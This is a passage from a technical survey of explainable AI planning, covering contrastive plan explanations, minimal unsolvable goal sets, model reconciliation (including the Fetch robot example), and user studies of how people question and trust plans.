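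Fox and colleagues anticipated this failure and proposed carrying out the plan up to the point where the person disagrees, applying the person's action, and forbidding the planner to return to the state just before that action. If the truck has already loaded the package, this rules out driving straight back to the depot, but not rejoining the old plan a few steps later by another road. They suggested that the system then report the cost of each branch up to the point where the branches meet, and let the person insert further actions.

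Krarup and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint, under which the suggested action must contribute to a goal. The changed model marks every fact that the action makes true, then every fact that results from an action relying on a marked fact, and so on. At least one goal must end up marked. They tested this on an example in which a user wants Tom to prepare shelf 4, which nobody needs. Under the simple constraint, Tom prepares the shelf but the robots don't use it, and the plan takes 23.0 units of time instead of 20.0. Under the stricter one, the plan takes 29.0 because Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again before carrying on to its destination. Preparing the shelf is now necessary for reaching a goal, but only because the plan includes this pointless stop. Ruling out such groups of useless actions would probably take repeated replanning, which Krarup and colleagues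 leave for future work.

Even a sensible alternative plan may not contain the reason the person wanted. Fox and colleagues describe a Mars mission with two rovers, in which the first rover collects a rock sample and the whole plan takes 53 units of time. When asked why the second rover doesn't collect the sample, the planner produces a plan that takes 63 units, in which the second rover does everything. The person may then ask why the first rover does nothing. If the planner has to use the first rover, it adds a drive for that rover and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. It finds no plan when the first rover has to achieve a goal without collecting the rock sample.

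The explanation is that the first rover can't reach the soil the mission needs, and only the second has a camera suitable for the photograph. Both facts follow from the planning model, but the replanning didn't produce either of them. Replanning shows how much worse a suggestion would make the plan, but the person may still have to work out why.

### What people ask

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions to find out which ones a system that answers questions about plans would have to handle.

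| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, rather than that one? | 35 |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why are these two actions in this order, rather than the reverse? | 10 |
| Why does this action happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does this action happen now, rather than earlier or later? | 6 |
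| Why does this action not happen within a certain period? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues class 151 of the questions, or 90%, as contrastive, and their method can turn all of these into constraints. That share may be too high, because in the largest group, of 75 questions, the foil is merely the absence of the action, which one could read into almost any question about an action. Some of those questions may have been about what the action was for. Naming the later action that depends on it would answer them better than a new plan would. The participants also knew the planning model well, which may be why only 11 questions began with "what" or "how".

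The method is fast enough for a conversation. Krarup and colleagues randomly generated 840 questions for 12 standard planning problems, and the typical increase in planning time was under four seconds on every problem. In 86 cases the planner found no plan within its limit of a few minutes. This does not prove that no plan existed, so a system should report that the search failed, not that a plan is impossible.

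Some of the random suggestions improved the plan. On one hard problem, in which trucks and hoists move and stack crates, replacing a single action cut the plan's duration from 256 to about 171. The constraint happened to steer the planner away from a bad part of the search. People who question a plan may be right even when they have less information than the planner, so a system should be able to adopt their alternative as well as give reasons against it.

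It is less clear whether this method helps people understand plans better. In a second study, 20 people explored the warehouse plan by asking questions. Ten saw the plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw them side by side without highlighting. The first group was more satisfied, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the second. But both groups received contrastive plans, so the study tested only the highlighting, and it measured satisfaction rather than understanding. Several participants still wanted to know the logic behind a choice, and one asked for "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

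### Goals that cannot be met together

People often ask for more than any plan can deliver, as Smith's rover scientists did, and need to know which of their goals conflict. A minimal unsolvable goal set identifies one such conflict. No plan can achieve all the goals in the set, but dropping any one makes the rest achievable.

Suppose the truck now has three packages to deliver, one each to the hospital, the market and a farm. It can carry all three and doesn't have to return. It uses the same amount of fuel on each road as before the roadworks: 4 units between depot and hospital, 3 between depot and market, and 4 between market and hospital. The only road to the farm starts at the depot, and driving it takes 5 units. We find the conflicts by working out the least fuel that each combination of deliveries needs.

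| Deliveries | Best route from the depot | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Market | 3 |
| Hospital | Hospital | 4 |
| Farm | Farm | 5 |
| Market and hospital | Market, hospital | 7 |
| Market and farm | Market, depot, farm | 11 |
| Hospital and farm | Hospital, depot, farm | 13 |
| All three | Market, hospital, depot, farm | 16 |

With a budget of 12 units, the truck cannot serve both the hospital and the farm, which together need 13, so it cannot serve all three sites either. The hospital and the farm form a minimal unsolvable set, because the truck can serve either one alone. The set of all three goals is not minimal, because dropping the market still leaves an unsolvable pair, so there is exactly one conflict. With 15 units, every pair is possible and the only conflict involves all three goals. With 10 units, there are two conflicts: the farm with the market, and the farm with the hospital.

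The program uses these sets to answer questions. Suppose the budget is 12 units and the current plan serves the market and the hospital. If the dispatcher asks why the truck doesn't go to the farm, the program looks for a conflict made up of the farm and goals the plan already meets. It finds the conflict between the farm and the hospital, removes the farm from the set, and replies that she would have to give up the hospital. With 15 units, it would reply that she couldn't keep both the hospital and the market.

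The dispatcher would learn less from a single alternative plan. A planner told only to include the farm might send the truck there and nowhere else, and she could conclude that the farm rules out the market too, although the two together need only 11 units. A minimal unsolvable set applies to all plans within the budget, so it doesn't depend on which one the planner happens to find. But it doesn't explain why the goals conflict, which in this case is because the truck has to return to the depot before it can drive to the farm.

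Three goals have eight subsets, but 19 goals have more than half a million, and the number of conflicts can also grow exponentially. Programs therefore usually calculate the conflicts before the person starts asking questions.

### Whether knowing the conflicts helps

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested these explanations with 100 participants in each of three domains: delivering packages with limited fuel, organising a parent's afternoon, and running a Mars rover. Many people took part in more than one. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for finding a combination with a high total. They chose some goals, learned whether a plan could achieve them and which other goals it met, and could keep trying for up to 30 minutes. Half could also ask why a goal was missing or why there was no plan.

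The participants with explanations found better combinations of goals, and their average score was higher in all three domains throughout the session. For the parent's afternoon, the difference was statistically significant the whole time. In the delivery task, both groups improved at the same rate at first, but the group without explanations slowed down sooner, and the difference was significant from 15 minutes on. In the Mars rover task, the group without explanations nearly caught up, and the final difference could easily have been due to chance. The rover task had 102 conflicts, compared with 37 for the deliveries and 25 for the afternoon, and people who had already used the tool in another domain did better at it than newcomers.

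The study's design probably exaggerated the benefit of the explanations. Eifler and colleagues excluded people who could have asked questions but never did. The group that couldn't ask questions had no equivalent test, so it may have kept more participants who were making little effort. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, though for the parent's afternoon it was large and consistent enough that I would be surprised if the exclusions accounted for all of it.

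*Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (Schmalz, Groß and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, gave everyone the explanations and varied the rest of the tool, with 30 people per version. One version showed the conflicts as a chart instead of a list. Another calculated no plans and used the stored conflicts to tell people whether their chosen goals were compatible. This took seconds, whereas calculating a plan took 25 seconds on average. Neither change consistently affected the scores. A modest effect could have gone unnoticed in groups this small, but the result suggests that people choosing between goals can manage with the conflicts alone.

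### Asking in ordinary language

In these studies people chose their questions from menus. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that lets people type their own questions. One language model identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns. A symbolic program then calculates the answer from the conflicts, and a second language model puts the result into sentences. A third language model suggests questions, because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of any.

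The symbolic program also calculates minimal correction sets to answer the question "How can I make this work?". A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. The truck with 10 units of fuel has two such sets, one containing only the farm and the other containing the market and the hospital.

Of the study's 131 participants, 66 used the language models, and 65 chose from fixed questions and received answers built from templates. Everyone had 15 minutes to plan a family's day with 19 possible goals and 224 conflicts. Out of a possible 27, the average scores were almost identical, 20.8 with the language models and 20.5 with the templates. But people rated the conversational version as significantly more helpful. This may be partly because the models were instructed to be nice and to draw the user into conversation.

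In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but the template group had no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that the conversations helped those who used them most. It could also mean that more determined participants asked more questions and scored higher.

Translation can introduce errors even when the underlying calculation is correct. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the typed or selected questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. In most of the other nine cases, it asked for a needless clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up and replied without a new calculation. They did not measure how accurately the answers were worded.

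With 15 units of fuel, the truck's only conflict involves all three deliveries. A model that shortened this to "the farm conflicts with the hospital" would be wrong, because those two deliveries need only 13 units. A correct answer can also mislead. The system interprets "Can I deliver to the farm?" as "Can I deliver to the farm without giving up anything in the current plan?" and may reply that it is impossible. A dispatcher who would happily drop the market delivery might then give up on the farm.

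A mistake in translating a new goal would be harder to notice, because the program would give a correct answer about the wrong goal. Fouilhé and colleagues built a translator for new goals but switched it off during the study so that everyone had the same task. Their interface restates a question as the system understood it before giving a calculated answer, so the user has a chance to catch a misreading.

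Horn and Gnad (2026), in *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, found a much larger benefit. Ten people new to planning answered questions about plans for stacking blocks, using a symbolic tool with and without a language model as its interface. They solved all 12 tasks in an average of 16 minutes with the model, compared with an average of 9.5 tasks in 45 minutes without it. But Horn and Gnad compared the model with cryptic typed commands, whereas Fouilhé and colleagues compared their system with a menu that was already easy to use.

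Horn and Gnad also saw the model make errors. It once reported a number that differed from the tool's output, and sometimes recommended an option other than the best one listed. When a participant switched to German, the model confused removing a requirement for an action with forbidding the action. Horn and Gnad suggest running important queries twice and making the model copy figures from the tool.

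### How much to say

A complete answer may be less convincing than a short answer or no answer at all. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied software agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A programmer gives such an agent a tree of goals and ways to achieve them, and the agent's reasons can be read from the tree.

In one example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to use the office kitchen. The full explanation has six parts: it wants kitchen coffee, it has a card, a colleague's card is also available, Ann is not in her office (where the coffee is better), it prefers its own card to a colleague's, and it prefers kitchen coffee to going to a shop. If the question is why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, it is enough to answer that it has a card and prefers to use its own.

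Winikoff showed people six scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. People received a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both systems, but neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation.

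Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. They may also have given readers more to disagree with. He regards both systems as trustworthy, so the loss of confidence is a drawback of the full explanations. If the systems had been making mistakes, the same doubts would have been useful.

People did not always prefer the shorter answers. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, because that would have applied equally to tossing it. The answer would not have helped someone wondering why the robot didn't wait. Winikoff recommends letting people state the alternative themselves, so the system doesn't have to guess it.

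## Explaining a plan by correcting what the person believes

Comparing a plan with someone's alternative helps only if that person accepts the planning model used to compare them. A dispatcher who hasn't heard that the bridge is closed won't accept that model, because in hers the direct route still costs 6 and the market route 9.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed model reconciliation as an alternative to explanations given only in the system's own terms, which they called soliloquies. In model reconciliation, the system works out which of the person's beliefs make the plan look wrong and corrects them.

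### The formal problem

To calculate with beliefs, we can break a planning model M into a set of elementary statements, Γ(M). Each statement has one of six forms: a fact is true at the start, a fact is part of the goal, an action requires a fact, an action makes a fact true, an action makes a fact false, or an action has a certain cost. The differences between two models are the statements that appear in only one of their sets.

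Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, give a compact definition. A model reconciliation problem consists of the system's model Mᴿ, its estimate of the person's mental model Mᴿₕ, and a plan π* that is optimal in Mᴿ. A candidate explanation has two parts:

- ε⁺, a set of statements to add, all of which are in Γ(Mᴿ) but missing from Γ(Mᴿₕ);
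- ε⁻, a set of statements to remove, all of which are in Γ(Mᴿₕ) but missing from Γ(Mᴿ).

Applying both to the person's model gives an updated model M̂, where Γ(M̂) = (Γ(Mᴿₕ) \ ε⁻) ∪ ε⁺. The explanation is valid if

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂),

where C*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan in M̂. Its size is the number of statements in the two parts together.

For the dispatcher, ε⁺ is empty and ε⁻ contains only the statement that the bridge is open at the start. Once she drops that belief, the direct route no longer works in her model, and the market route has the lowest cost, 9. She may still be wrong about many other things, such as the cost of driving to the farm, but those errors don't affect this plan.

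The definition requires every correction to agree with the system's own model, which rules out white lies like the one the personal assistant tells in the first section.

The definition also requires the plan to be optimal in the system's model. Suppose the town has a tunnel through which the delivery would cost 7, and the dispatcher wrongly thinks it is closed. Without this requirement, the system could propose the market route and tell her only about the bridge. Everything it said would be true, and the market route would look best to her although the tunnel is cheaper. A planner that can't guarantee optimal plans, such as a language model, may not meet this requirement.

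### The Fetch robot

The main example in the 2017 paper is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone new to the robot wouldn't guess this.

| Action | In the robot's model | In the person's model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Requires the robot to be at the starting place, with its arm tucked and its torso lowered | Requires the robot to be at the starting place |
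| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

The robot has to carry a block from one place to another. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. The person expects the same plan without the tuck. If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 and the expected plan costs 3, so the tuck looks like wasted effort.

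The models differ in three statements, and the robot could tell the person any combination of them. The table shows what would follow in each case.

| What the robot tells the person | Cheapest way to deliver the block in her updated model | Does the robot's plan look optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Move without preparation | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Tuck, then move | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Crouch, then move | No, it seems to fail |
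| Tucking also lowers the torso | Move without preparation | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Tuck, crouch, then move | No, it seems to fail |
| Moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking also lowers the torso | Tuck, then move | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking also lowers it | Tuck or crouch, then move | Yes, but crouching looks just as good |
| All three statements | Tuck, then move | Yes |

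The shortest explanation that works is that moving requires a tucked arm. But suppose the person later reads in the manual that moving also requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so she thinks the robot has to tuck and crouch. The plan she had accepted now seems to fail at the third step, although everything she has learned is true.

Chakraborti and colleagues offer a longer explanation that still holds after such discoveries: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking also lowers it. Learning the remaining difference, that moving requires a tucked arm, can't make the plan look wrong. Another pair in the table, that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking also lowers the torso, has the same property. That pair seems better to me because it doesn't leave the person wondering why the robot tucked its arm instead of just crouching. The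 formal definition doesn't distinguish between the two pairs, because a plan counts as optimal even if another plan is equally good.

People may prefer some explanations to others that are equally good in theory. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, cite an earlier study of theirs in which people seemed to prefer explanations about the effects of actions. A designer can allow for such preferences by giving the less preferred corrections a higher penalty, so that the program avoids them where it can.

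### Four kinds of explanation

The Fetch example shows that a short explanation may not last. Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation, which balance length, durability and ease of calculation differently.

- A **whole-model patch** gives every difference between the two models.
- A **plan patch** gives every difference in the costs, preconditions and effects of the actions in the plan.
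- A **minimally complete explanation** is a smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's model.
- A **minimally monotonic explanation** is a smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal and keeps it optimal whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about later.

| Kind | Statements in the Fetch example | Always makes the plan optimal? | Always survives later corrections? | How a program finds it |
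|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model patch | 3 | Yes | Yes | Compares the models |
| Plan patch | 3 | No | No | Compares the actions in the plan |
| Minimally complete | 1 | Yes | No | Searches through possible models |
| Minimally monotonic | 2 | Yes | Yes | Searches through possible models, usually for longer |

A plan patch can include an unnecessary correction and still omit a necessary one. Suppose the dispatcher thinks that unloading costs 2 instead of 1 and that the bridge is open. A plan patch for the market route would correct the cost of unloading, which is the same on every route. It would leave out the bridge because the truck's plan doesn't use it, so she would still prefer the direct route.

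The choice between the two minimal kinds depends mainly on how long the person will work with the system. A minimally complete explanation is enough for someone who has to approve one plan. Someone who uses the system every day will keep learning about it, partly from explanations of other plans, and any of those explanations could undermine an earlier one. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to medicine, where doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues but must not contradict themselves as treatment goes on.

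### Searching through models

An ordinary planner searches through states of the world. To find a minimally complete explanation, a program searches through versions of the person's model.

1. It starts with the person's current model and finds the cheapest plan there, which is the plan she presumably expects. If the system's plan is just as cheap, there is nothing to explain.
2. Otherwise, it tries each model that is one correction away, by adding a missing statement or removing a false one.
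3. It finds the cost of an optimal plan in each of these models and stops if the system's plan is equally cheap.
4. If no single correction works, it tries pairs, then sets of three, and so on.

The first set of corrections that works is a minimally complete explanation because the program has already tried all the smaller sets. To save time, the program first tries corrections that concern an action in the system's plan or in the plan the person currently expects. At least one of the missing corrections must concern such an action, since correcting any other action does not change the cost of either plan.

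The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the system's model and looking for the largest set of differences that the system can safely leave uncorrected. In the Fetch example, the person can be unaware that moving requires a tucked arm or that it requires a lowered torso, but not both, and she must know that tucking lowers the torso. Once the program finds that a set of omissions makes the plan look wrong, it can skip every larger set that contains it. In four block-stacking problems with 10 differences each, this rule reduced the number of models examined from a possible 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

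### Sizes and running times

Chakraborti and colleagues tested these methods on four problems in each of three standard planning domains. They created the person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the system's model.

| Domain | Differences between the models | Minimally complete: statements | Minimally complete: seconds | Minimally monotonic: statements | Minimally monotonic: seconds |
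|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2–3 | 12–127 | 3–5 | 305–1,101 |
| Planetary rovers | 10 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 1–2 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Delivering packages | 5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 4–5 | 9–14 |

In two of the block-stacking problems and three of the rover problems, a minimally complete explanation needed only 2 statements, although the models had 10 differences. In the delivery problems, the program had to reveal four or all five of the differences. How much an explanation can leave out therefore depends heavily on the domain. The differences tested were random deletions, which real misunderstandings are not, so a real user might need to hear more or less than these figures suggest.

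The time needed to find an explanation grew steeply with the number of differences between the models. In a separate test on block-stacking problems, finding a minimally complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in 3 statements, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours when they differed in 10. Three differences allow 8 combinations of corrections, while 10 allow 1,024, and the program may have to solve a planning problem for each one.

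A faster version replaces the test for optimality with three simpler checks. The plan must work in the updated model. Either it must have a lower cost in that model than it did before the update, or the plan the person expected must no longer work. Finally, each action must contribute to a later action or to the goal. In most of the problems, this version gave explanations of the same size and saved little time. In two delivery problems it was almost three times as fast, but it gave 3 statements where 5 were necessary, so the person's model would still have contained a better plan.

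Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati proved that the difficulty lies in the problem itself. An explanation always exists, because the system can easily list every difference between the two models. But deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in a class that researchers believe is harder than NP. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in NP, but even checking a proposed explanation is hard, because the computer has to rule out every shorter plan in the updated model. The proof covers planning models in which all actions have the same cost.

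Newer methods have not made the simple search obsolete. In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (2026), Sreedharan and Bercher compared four methods on 100 problems in which the models differed in five facts about the starting state. One was a simple search that tried smaller sets of corrections first. Another, from *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020), uses a solver for logical formulas. Sreedharan and Bercher added two methods that translate the task into other kinds of planning problem, so that existing planners can solve it.

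The more successful translation turns the explanation into a two-player game. The leader chooses corrections and carries out the system's plan in the corrected model. The follower then looks for a shorter plan. If the system's plan works and the follower finds no shorter one, the corrections are a valid explanation. The other translation uses actions with unpredictable outcomes to represent all possible shorter plans.

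The game and the plain search both solved all 100 problems within the 30-minute limit. The logical solver solved 70 and the other translation 18. Average times for each group of five problems ranged from about 2 to 50 seconds for the plain search and from 0.2 to 328 seconds for the game. The plain search probably did well because the explanations were short, averaging between 1 and 3.6 facts. The plans had at most 22 actions, so these times may not hold for plans with hundreds of steps.

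### A test with people

The algorithms guarantee only that a plan is optimal in a formal model of what someone believes. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2019), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues examined how people give and receive such explanations. They simulated the search-and-rescue mission from the first section, in which the robot has an accurate map and the commander outside has an outdated one.

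In the first part, 22 students played the robot. They saw both maps and, for each of 12 plans, had to mark corrections on the commander's map to show that the plan was correct and optimal. Twelve students had no limit on what they could include, and most of their explanations gave every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

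The researchers had expected both groups to leave out irrelevant details. They suggest that the first group didn't because the maps had few differences and there was no time pressure. If so, people leave out irrelevant details when communicating them takes too much time or effort, and a system with only a few corrections to make could give all of them.

The study can't show that people would naturally explain plans by correcting beliefs, because the instructions told participants to annotate the map. Most participants agreed that the corrections were necessary, but they were less sure that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some participants compared the plan's cost with that of a route the commander might have preferred. Some left out corrections that the commander could infer from events, such as that a corridor was clear because the robot had driven through it.

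In the second part, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw a plan and had to decide whether it was optimal or workable but not optimal. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. They could skip a map without penalty. The researchers also threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan that couldn't work, although the robot never proposed one.

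People who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly, even when they received a plan patch that left open whether the plan was optimal. Because the researchers counted only these people's answers, and every participant could ask, the study can't show how much the explanations improved people's judgments. Most participants also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. Since every plan worked, we don't know whether the explanations would have helped them distrust a bad one.

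According to the theory, people need an explanation when a plan is suboptimal in their own model. But participants shown such a plan didn't ask for one about 40% of the time. The point penalty for asking is unlikely to be the reason. A right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so for anyone who meant to answer, asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points.

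The researchers think many participants hadn't noticed a better route on their map. Participants also knew the robot's map might differ from theirs, so some may have assumed the robot had a good reason for its choice.

Participants also questioned plans that, according to the theory, nobody should question. These plans were explicable, meaning that they were already optimal on the participant's own map, but people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. This was considerably less often than for the other plans, so matching people's expectations did reduce the need for explanation. The researchers attribute the remaining questions partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of finding the best route. Without that effort, a participant may not realize that the plan already follows the best route on her map.

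### People who plan less well than the system

Both results cast doubt on the assumption that people can find an optimal plan in their own model as reliably as the planner can. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest two ways to relax it. The first is to require only that the plan's cost be close to the optimum in the updated model:

|C(π*, M̂) − C*(M̂)| < δ,

where δ is a difference too small for the person to notice. If the dispatcher overlooks differences of less than 2, she won't question a plan that costs 7 when the best costs 6. The second is to compare the plan only with the few alternatives that the person is likely to think of.

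Both changes can shorten an explanation, because the system has fewer objections to answer. But they don't help a person who already has all the relevant facts and still can't see why the plan is good, because the two models already agree and the system has nothing to correct.

Such a person needs help with the calculation, which the contrastive method in the previous section provides. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* doesn't assume that either side plans optimally or knows the other's model. It describes its method as a special case of model reconciliation, in which the system temporarily changes its own model to include the person's suggestion. The two methods work well together, since the system could first tell the dispatcher that the bridge is closed, then let her propose another route and show her the consequences.

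### Explaining something other than optimality

People don't always want to know whether a plan is the best of all possible plans. If the dispatcher names an alternative π̂, the system only has to show that its own plan works and is cheaper:

C(π*, M̂) < C(π̂, M̂).

Suppose she wrongly believes that the bridge and a ferry are both available, and that the delivery would cost 6 by bridge and 7 by ferry. To show her that the market route is optimal, an explanation must tell her that neither is available. If she asks only why the truck doesn't use the bridge, it's enough to tell her that the bridge is unavailable. That answer is shorter, but she may then ask about the ferry.

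Or she might only want to know whether the plan will work. The method in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* can produce explanations that address this question as well as whether the plan is optimal. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati generalise the idea to any property of a decision that the system and the person should agree on.

Sarwar uses model reconciliation to explain one such property, that no plan exists. The person believes the goal is achievable, and the system corrects the beliefs that make it seem so. To find the causes, it looks for minimal sets of conflicting numerical constraints, which resemble the minimal unsolvable goal sets in the previous section.

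An explanation may also have to satisfy several people with different beliefs. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot must collect tools from a colleague inside the building before gathering data elsewhere. The commander outside wrongly thinks one path is clear and another is closed. The colleague makes both mistakes and also wrongly thinks a third path is blocked. The robot can give both of them the same three corrections, although the commander needs only two. Separate explanations would be shorter for some listeners but might leave the team with conflicting beliefs about the building. The same approach works when the system is unsure what one person believes, because it can treat each possible set of beliefs as a separate listener.

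### When the system is wrong

Model reconciliation moves the person's beliefs towards the system's model, even when the model is wrong. If the dispatcher watched workers reopen the bridge an hour ago but the system's model still lists it as closed, the system will try to convince her that it is closed. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a system can explain only what it takes to be true, and that in a longer dialogue it may have to change its own model.

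Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a dialogue for a wheelchair with a robotic arm, designed for people with severe motor impairments. The user might ask why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup. The robot then checks, with the help of a language model, whether it knows this kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether it has located the cup, and whether an unmet precondition is blocking the action. It reports the mismatch it finds. The system doesn't need a complete model of the user's beliefs, because it can infer the relevant belief from the question. The explanation doesn't need to address optimality either, since the user wants to know why the robot can't act at all.

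The user can then correct the robot. If it won't open a drawer because its model lists the drawer as already open, she can tell it that the drawer is closed, and it updates the model. If the robot hasn't located an object, a second program checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, the robot adds the object to its model because the user says it is there, and asks her to steer the arm towards it so that it can record the position. These corrections cover only the current scene. Teaching the robot a new kind of object or a new skill usually requires an expert.

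This design lets the user overrule the robot's sensors. That makes sense when she is sitting next to the drawer and can see it. It would be riskier with Fetch, because an operator who wrongly insisted that the arm was already tucked could cause the robot to tip over.

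## Finding out what the person believes and which words they understand

Model reconciliation depends on an estimate of the person's mental model, and few systems start with one. Designers have four main ways to get this estimate.

| Way to estimate the mental model | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a shared starting point, such as the same building plan | Almost nothing | The person never studied the plan closely, or has had other news since |
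| Ask the person | Her time and attention | The question gives away the answer, or nobody thinks to ask the one that matters |
| Learn from her reactions | Many observations of the same person | A reaction fits several beliefs, and silence fits even more |
| Keep a set of possible models | Longer explanations and more computation | Her actual model is not in the set |

Reactions are easy to misread. In the search-and-rescue study in the previous section, people often failed to question plans that should have looked wrong to them, so silence is a poor sign of agreement. Learning also needs data, and Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati consider it unrealistic to expect a large collection of example plans from the person (*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*).

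Some systems use something much simpler than a planning model. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a robot that keeps a list, for each user, of the actions that user expects next, and explains itself when it is about to do something else. Someone who told it to clean the kitchen expects it to drive there, while another member of the household may not. The robot can determine from the list when to explain, but not which belief caused the surprise, so it reports what triggered its action, for example that it is going to open the dishwasher door because the door is closed.

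### One explanation for several possible models

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati have the system represent the person's mental model as a planning model in which some statements are uncertain. Each uncertain statement may or may not be part of the person's mental model, so *k* of them give 2ᵏ possible models. In their search-and-rescue example, four statements about the commander's beliefs are uncertain, so the robot has 16 models to consider.

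The delivery problem gives an example with two possible sets of beliefs. As in the previous section, neither the bridge nor the ferry is available, so the truck takes the market route. The system knows that the dispatcher thinks the bridge is open, but it doesn't know whether she thinks the ferry is running. The table gives the plan that would look cheapest to her in each case.

| What the system tells her | If she thinks the ferry is running | If she knows it isn't |
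|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bridge, 6 | Bridge, 6 |
| The bridge is closed | Ferry, 7 | Market, 9 |
| The ferry isn't running | Bridge, 6 | Bridge, 6 |
| Both | Market, 9 | Market, 9 |

Only the last explanation works whichever model she has. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conformant explanation. They define the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the models in which it works. If the system is 90% sure that she knows about the ferry, mentioning only the bridge has a robustness of 0.9. A conformant explanation always has a robustness of 1. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) also uses probabilities for what the person believes, but treats the system's own model as certain.

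Ten uncertain details would give 1,024 possible models, but the program has to examine only two. In the easiest model, every uncertain fact that would help a plan is true and no uncertain precondition applies. In the hardest, those facts are all false and every uncertain precondition applies. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all of them. Any plan that works in one of the models also works in the easiest, so if no plan is better than the system's there, none is better in any other model. With 16 models, this method took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for finding an explanation for each model separately, but with two models it saved no time.

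A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know, which Sreedharan and colleagues warn can annoy them and reduce trust. The system could avoid this by first asking the dispatcher whether the ferry is running. If she says no, the system needs to mention only the bridge.

Asking the person questions shortened explanations only slightly in a test by Sreedharan and colleagues. They used 15 standard planning problems, with a program answering in the person's place. Asking made the explanation one statement shorter in seven problems and no shorter in the other eight, and it took 25 questions in all. Most people would probably rather hear a redundant fact than answer three questions to avoid it. Questions make more sense where one answer can rule out a long list of corrections.

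The wording of a question can also change what the person believes. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, the robot asks the commander whether she knows that a path has collapsed. The question is meant to test whether she knew, but it also tells her about the collapse. When she says yes, the robot concludes that its plan looks optimal in every model she might have, and it explains nothing further, even if she is wrong about other paths. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting someone's ignorance in this way could count as lying by omission.

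### Fitting the detail to the person's expertise

People may also hold a simpler model than the system's. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a hypothetical Mars rover that returns to base before going to observe a sandstorm. An operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the vantage point. For most operators, a good answer is that the rover needs a new battery pack to observe the storm for 30 minutes. The engineer who designed the rover's planner may need only the number of the battery pack it is carrying.

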